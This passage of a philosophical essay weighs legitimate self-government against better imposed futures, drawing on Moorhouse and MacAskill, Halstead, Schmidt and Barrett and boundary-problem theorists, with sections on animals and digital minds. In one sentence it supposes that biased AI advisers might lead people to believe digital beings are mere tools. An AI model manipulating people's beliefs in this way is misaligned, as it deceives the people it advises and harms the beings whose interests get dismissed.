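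Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use gambles like these to define how good futures are. On their definition, a near-ideal future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the near-ideal future and extinction is better than the other future for certain. On this scale, saying that the self-made future is worth 60 and the imposed one 90 means that a two-thirds chance of the imposed future, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as the self-made one for certain. Most people would probably refuse that gamble with everybody's lives. If so, either they are more cautious than the definition allows or they don't think the ruler's future is 50% better.

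### A narrow target

The example may also understate the stakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most plausible futures fall far short of the best. They compare futures with a *best feasible future*, roughly what humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99% of possibilities. A future is "near-best" if it has at least 90% of that value, and "mostly-great" if it has at least half.

"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people, who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over and nature has recovered. This sounds close to ideal, and everybody living in it might be content, but the paper argues that it could still miss most of the available value. It is confined to one solar system, while billions of galaxies are within reach. People might also have the wrong idea of what makes a life go well, or settle too early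 on values they would have rejected after more thought.

To show how a few mistakes could have this effect, they suppose that a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, and only one in a thousand has a value above about 0.48. A future that does well on four factors can still be nearly worthless because of the fifth.

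A process view could change this picture in different ways. If legitimacy is a sixth factor, the average falls to about 0.016, and good futures become even rarer, because a future can now fail through its history as well as its contents. But if the process partly determines which future is right for a civilisation, as in the extension of Rawls's quasi-pure procedural justice, good futures become easier to reach, because any acceptable future would be right if people chose it. If legitimacy is a constraint, it rules out some ways of reaching futures without changing their value. Moorhouse and MacAskill's framework allows for constraints but excludes giving legitimacy strict priority over outcomes. In their framework, a small enough risk of something worse can always be worth taking for something better, whereas under strict priority no improvement is worth any risk of illegitimacy.

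If the best futures are this much better than average ones, putting process first means giving up a great deal of value. Suppose a free civilisation would get the average result of 0.03 and the ruler could reliably reach 0.48. His future is 16 times as good, so the self-made future is better only if being imposed removes more than 93% of a future's value. On the outcome view, even a ruler who had a 7% chance of reaching 0.48 and otherwise produced nothing of value would be better than the free civilisation.

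But a ruler can also easily miss a narrow target. If his choices were no better than random, he would average 0.03 too, and a free civilisation is more likely to notice its mistakes. So on this model, a ruler who knew the answer would be much more valuable, but we have more reason to doubt anyone who claims to know it.

How much outcome may be given up for process also depends on which theory of value is right. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia 0.8 of the value of the best feasible future on views that limit how good things can get, but only 0.0001 on a view with no limit. Someone who accepts a limit can prefer a self-made common-sense utopia to an imposed ideal future if imposing a future removes more than 20% of its value. On the view without a limit, imposing it would have to remove more than 99.99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most plausible views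 are demanding, including most of those with limits.

A defender of process might refuse to assign numerical values to futures at all. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises another of MacAskill's theories, on which additional lives add less and less value as they become more alike. It objects to the idea that a theorist can work out the best future, because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about it. If this is right, nobody can know in advance that one future is worth 60 and another 90. But the Cosmos Institute also accepts that some futures are much better than others. If we can recognise a clearly better future, we can still ask whether to impose it, even without giving it a number.

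### Longtermism and legitimacy

Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate that, even if humanity never leaves Earth, we should expect 10,000 future people for every person alive today. This gives longtermists what Schmidt and Barrett call the *Stakes-Sensitivity Argument*. On this argument, results largely outweigh considerations such as justice and legitimacy when the stakes are very high. The stakes are very high when we choose institutions that will significantly affect the distant future, so results should largely determine which ones we choose.

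Schmidt and Barrett think that legitimacy conflicts with longtermism more sharply than freedom or equality does. A longtermist who values freedom can try to give future people more of it. But legitimacy is a right to rule, and a government that lacks this right can't make up for it by helping later governments gain it. On common theories, the right depends on present citizens. Most of them don't share longtermists' priorities, so a government that pursued those priorities anyway might be acting illegitimately.

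Some longtermist policies, such as preventing pandemics, avoid the problem because they also help people alive today. The philosopher Ross Mittiga argues that governments can legitimately do things in an emergency that they couldn't otherwise, as many did during COVID-19, and that climate change may be a continuing emergency. A longtermist could make the same argument about protecting the long-term future. Schmidt and Barrett reply that most theorists think a government can't gain legitimacy by doing enough good, though it can lose it by doing terrible things. They add that a permanent state of emergency should worry longtermists in particular, because it could lead to totalitarian rule or lock in bad values.

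The philosopher Tyler John argues that governments need to be legitimate because they do something to the people they rule, such as coerce or dominate them, and that they do the same to future people. If so, a government that ignores future people may be illegitimate even if everyone alive supports it. Ludvig Beckman denies that present governments rule future people, because future people can repeal any law they inherit. This is a good answer for tax law, but not for climate change, which future people can't undo by repealing a law.

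Democracies may be well suited to the long term, even though their politicians worry about the next election. Authoritarian governments have poor environmental records, and Schmidt and Barrett report that the only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy. This doesn't show that democracy is the cause, since democracies also tend to be richer.

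Many defenders of democracy accept that very bad results can justify overriding it. *High Stakes Instrumentalism* (Halstead 2016) argues that nearly all of them do. Thomas Christiano, for example, lets majorities decide how to distribute wealth once everyone has enough, but would allow undemocratic institutions to protect basic liberties and an economic minimum. Theorists like Christiano usually seem to assume that rich democracies rarely act unjustly enough for the exception to apply.

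Halstead thinks they do it all the time, and with public support. One of his examples is drug policy. In Florida, selling ten grams of ecstasy carried a minimum sentence of three years. By the figures he cites, ecstasy causes acute harm about once in 10,000 exposures, and horse riding about once in 350. His other examples include disastrous wars, greenhouse gas emissions, factory farming and the treatment of the world's poor.

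It doesn't follow that experts should take over. That conclusion also requires an undemocratic procedure that avoids these injustices, and Halstead says he isn't sure there is one. In the worked example, he gives reasons to think that the self-made future is worth less than 60, but no reason to think that anybody can deliver the future worth 90.

### Beings without a voice

In several of Halstead's cases, most of the victims had no part in the decision. The worked example omits this because it doesn't specify who loses the 30 points.

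Suppose that the people who govern themselves bear the loss, because their roads and hospitals are worse than the ones the ruler would have given them. They might reasonably accept this, as someone might turn down a well-paid job to work for herself. Now suppose that the people are equally well off in both futures, and the only difference in outcome is that animals suffer more on the self-governing people's farms. These people's debates were open, everyone could vote, and nobody used force or deception on anyone else in the debate. A bonus of 40 for legitimacy still makes their future better than the ruler's. But the animals now bear the loss for something that only the people get.

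Halstead reports that nine out of ten pregnant sows in America live in crates so small they can hardly move. It makes no difference to a sow whether the people who allowed this listened to one another first. Carlsmith raises a similar objection to the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. He argues in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* that this distinction doesn't matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed.

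A defender of process can reply that it often does matter to victims how a harm came about. Someone who loses her land to a new railway after a fair vote has less to complain about than someone whose land a general seized for the same railway. But this is because she had a say. Waldron thought that a legitimate procedure has to give the losing side a reason to accept the decision. A fair hearing may give the landowner such a reason, but it can't give one to a sow or to somebody born 300 years later.

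Future minds may be in the sow's position too. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people will own digital beings as they now own software. People could find it convenient to believe that these beings are mere tools, and biased AI advisers might encourage that belief. Such a society might be admirably democratic among its citizens even though most of the beings in it were property.

This objection is harder to answer than the ones about large numbers. A defender of process can deny that huge benefits to possible people outweigh self-government, but here she would have to tell the victims that other people's self-government outweighs their suffering.

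### Who has to be included?

She could say that a process that harms beings it left out was never legitimate. She then has to say who should have been included, a question political theorists call the *boundary problem*. People can't settle this just by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote.

A natural answer is the *all-affected principle*, that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. But who is affected may depend on what people decide. A city's decision to build an airport affects the villagers under the flight path, but a decision not to build it may not affect them at all. So we might not know who should have voted until after the vote. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) is the best-known defence of an expansive version, which includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This could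 give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that only Goodin's version of the principle is coherent, but that this version can't be used to draw boundaries, which is what people wanted the principle for. In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) proposes a narrower version that covers everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. This still seems to include a great many future people, since climate policy will foreseeably affect whoever is alive in 2200.

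The *non-identity problem* is a complication. A large change in policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born. Someone born in 2200 under a bad climate policy might never have existed under a good one, so it is unclear whether the policy made her worse off. The problem does not arise for the sows on a farm today, at least when considering how people treat them from now on.

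Another answer is to include everyone subject to a decision, meaning everyone it binds or coerces. This seems to exclude foreigners who merely suffer from a country's pollution, and on Beckman's view it excludes future people too. It isn't clear what it implies for animals, who can't obey a law but do live under coercion.

Animals and unborn people can't vote, but Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent beings who can't take part, such as future generations. If each future person's interests got one vote, and there were 10,000 future people for every present one, the proxies would win every time. They would govern everyone alive on behalf of people who couldn't correct them, which is very close to the benevolent ruler's position. If the proxies had only a tenth of the votes, a majority could keep ignoring the beings they represent.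 A proxy for a pig would also need some standard for judging which results are good for it, because the pig has no political opinions for her to follow.

Digital minds raise the opposite problem, because they might be able to vote on their own behalf. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if digital beings had full voting rights and multiplied faster than people, they would soon control most of society. On views that place special importance on human values, this could mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

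### Rights and floors

A defender of process could say that everyone has rights no process may violate, instead of trying to include everyone in the process. A majority could then choose its own laws, language and religion, but it couldn't torture animals or enslave digital minds, however fairly it voted. This fits with the exceptions Walzer and Carlsmith make to leaving other societies alone. Rights also protect beings who could never take part in a debate, and nobody has to guess how they would have voted.

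The difficulty is who decides what the rights are. If the people in the process decide, beings without a voice still depend on the same majority. If a court decides, then on Halstead's definition the procedure is undemocratic whenever the judges overrule the majority. He doesn't mean this as a criticism, but it shows that the process no longer determines the outcome. The judges could also be wrong about who has rights, and there may be nobody in court to point out the mistake.

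Or she could concede that outcomes must meet a minimum standard. A legitimate process wouldn't justify a result below that minimum, though legitimacy can count for a great deal above it. Halstead points out two ways of understanding this. Self-government might still have value below the minimum but be outweighed, in which case we should regret overriding it. Or people might have no right to govern themselves in ways that cause severe injustice, in which case there is nothing to regret. The second version seems better for factory farms, since it would be strange to regret that farmers had lost their say over whether to torture pigs.

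A democratic reform that ended the cruelty would meet the floor as well as a ruler would, and Halstead's principle leaves open which to choose. A defender of process can then prefer the reform for its own sake. Kapelner, in a dissertation on democracy, similarly argues that democracy has a value of its own, which emergencies can outweigh but which gives us strong reason to cure its faults by making it more democratic. Preferring the reform is reasonable if it would come soon. If it would take a century of debate, a great many pigs would live and die in the meantime, and the defender has to say how long a delay is acceptable.

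She also has to decide whether the floor applies only to harm or also to missed opportunities. Suppose the self-made civilisation treats every being in it well, but stays on one planet and never creates the billions of happy people whom the ruler would have created elsewhere. Nobody in its future has a complaint, and people who never exist can't have one. A floor that only forbids harm permits this. On the outcome view without a limit, the civilisation has given up nearly all the value it could have had. Anyone who finds that verdict absurd has a reason to doubt that all the value in a future belongs on a single scale, and this reason doesn't depend on how the civilisation made its choice.
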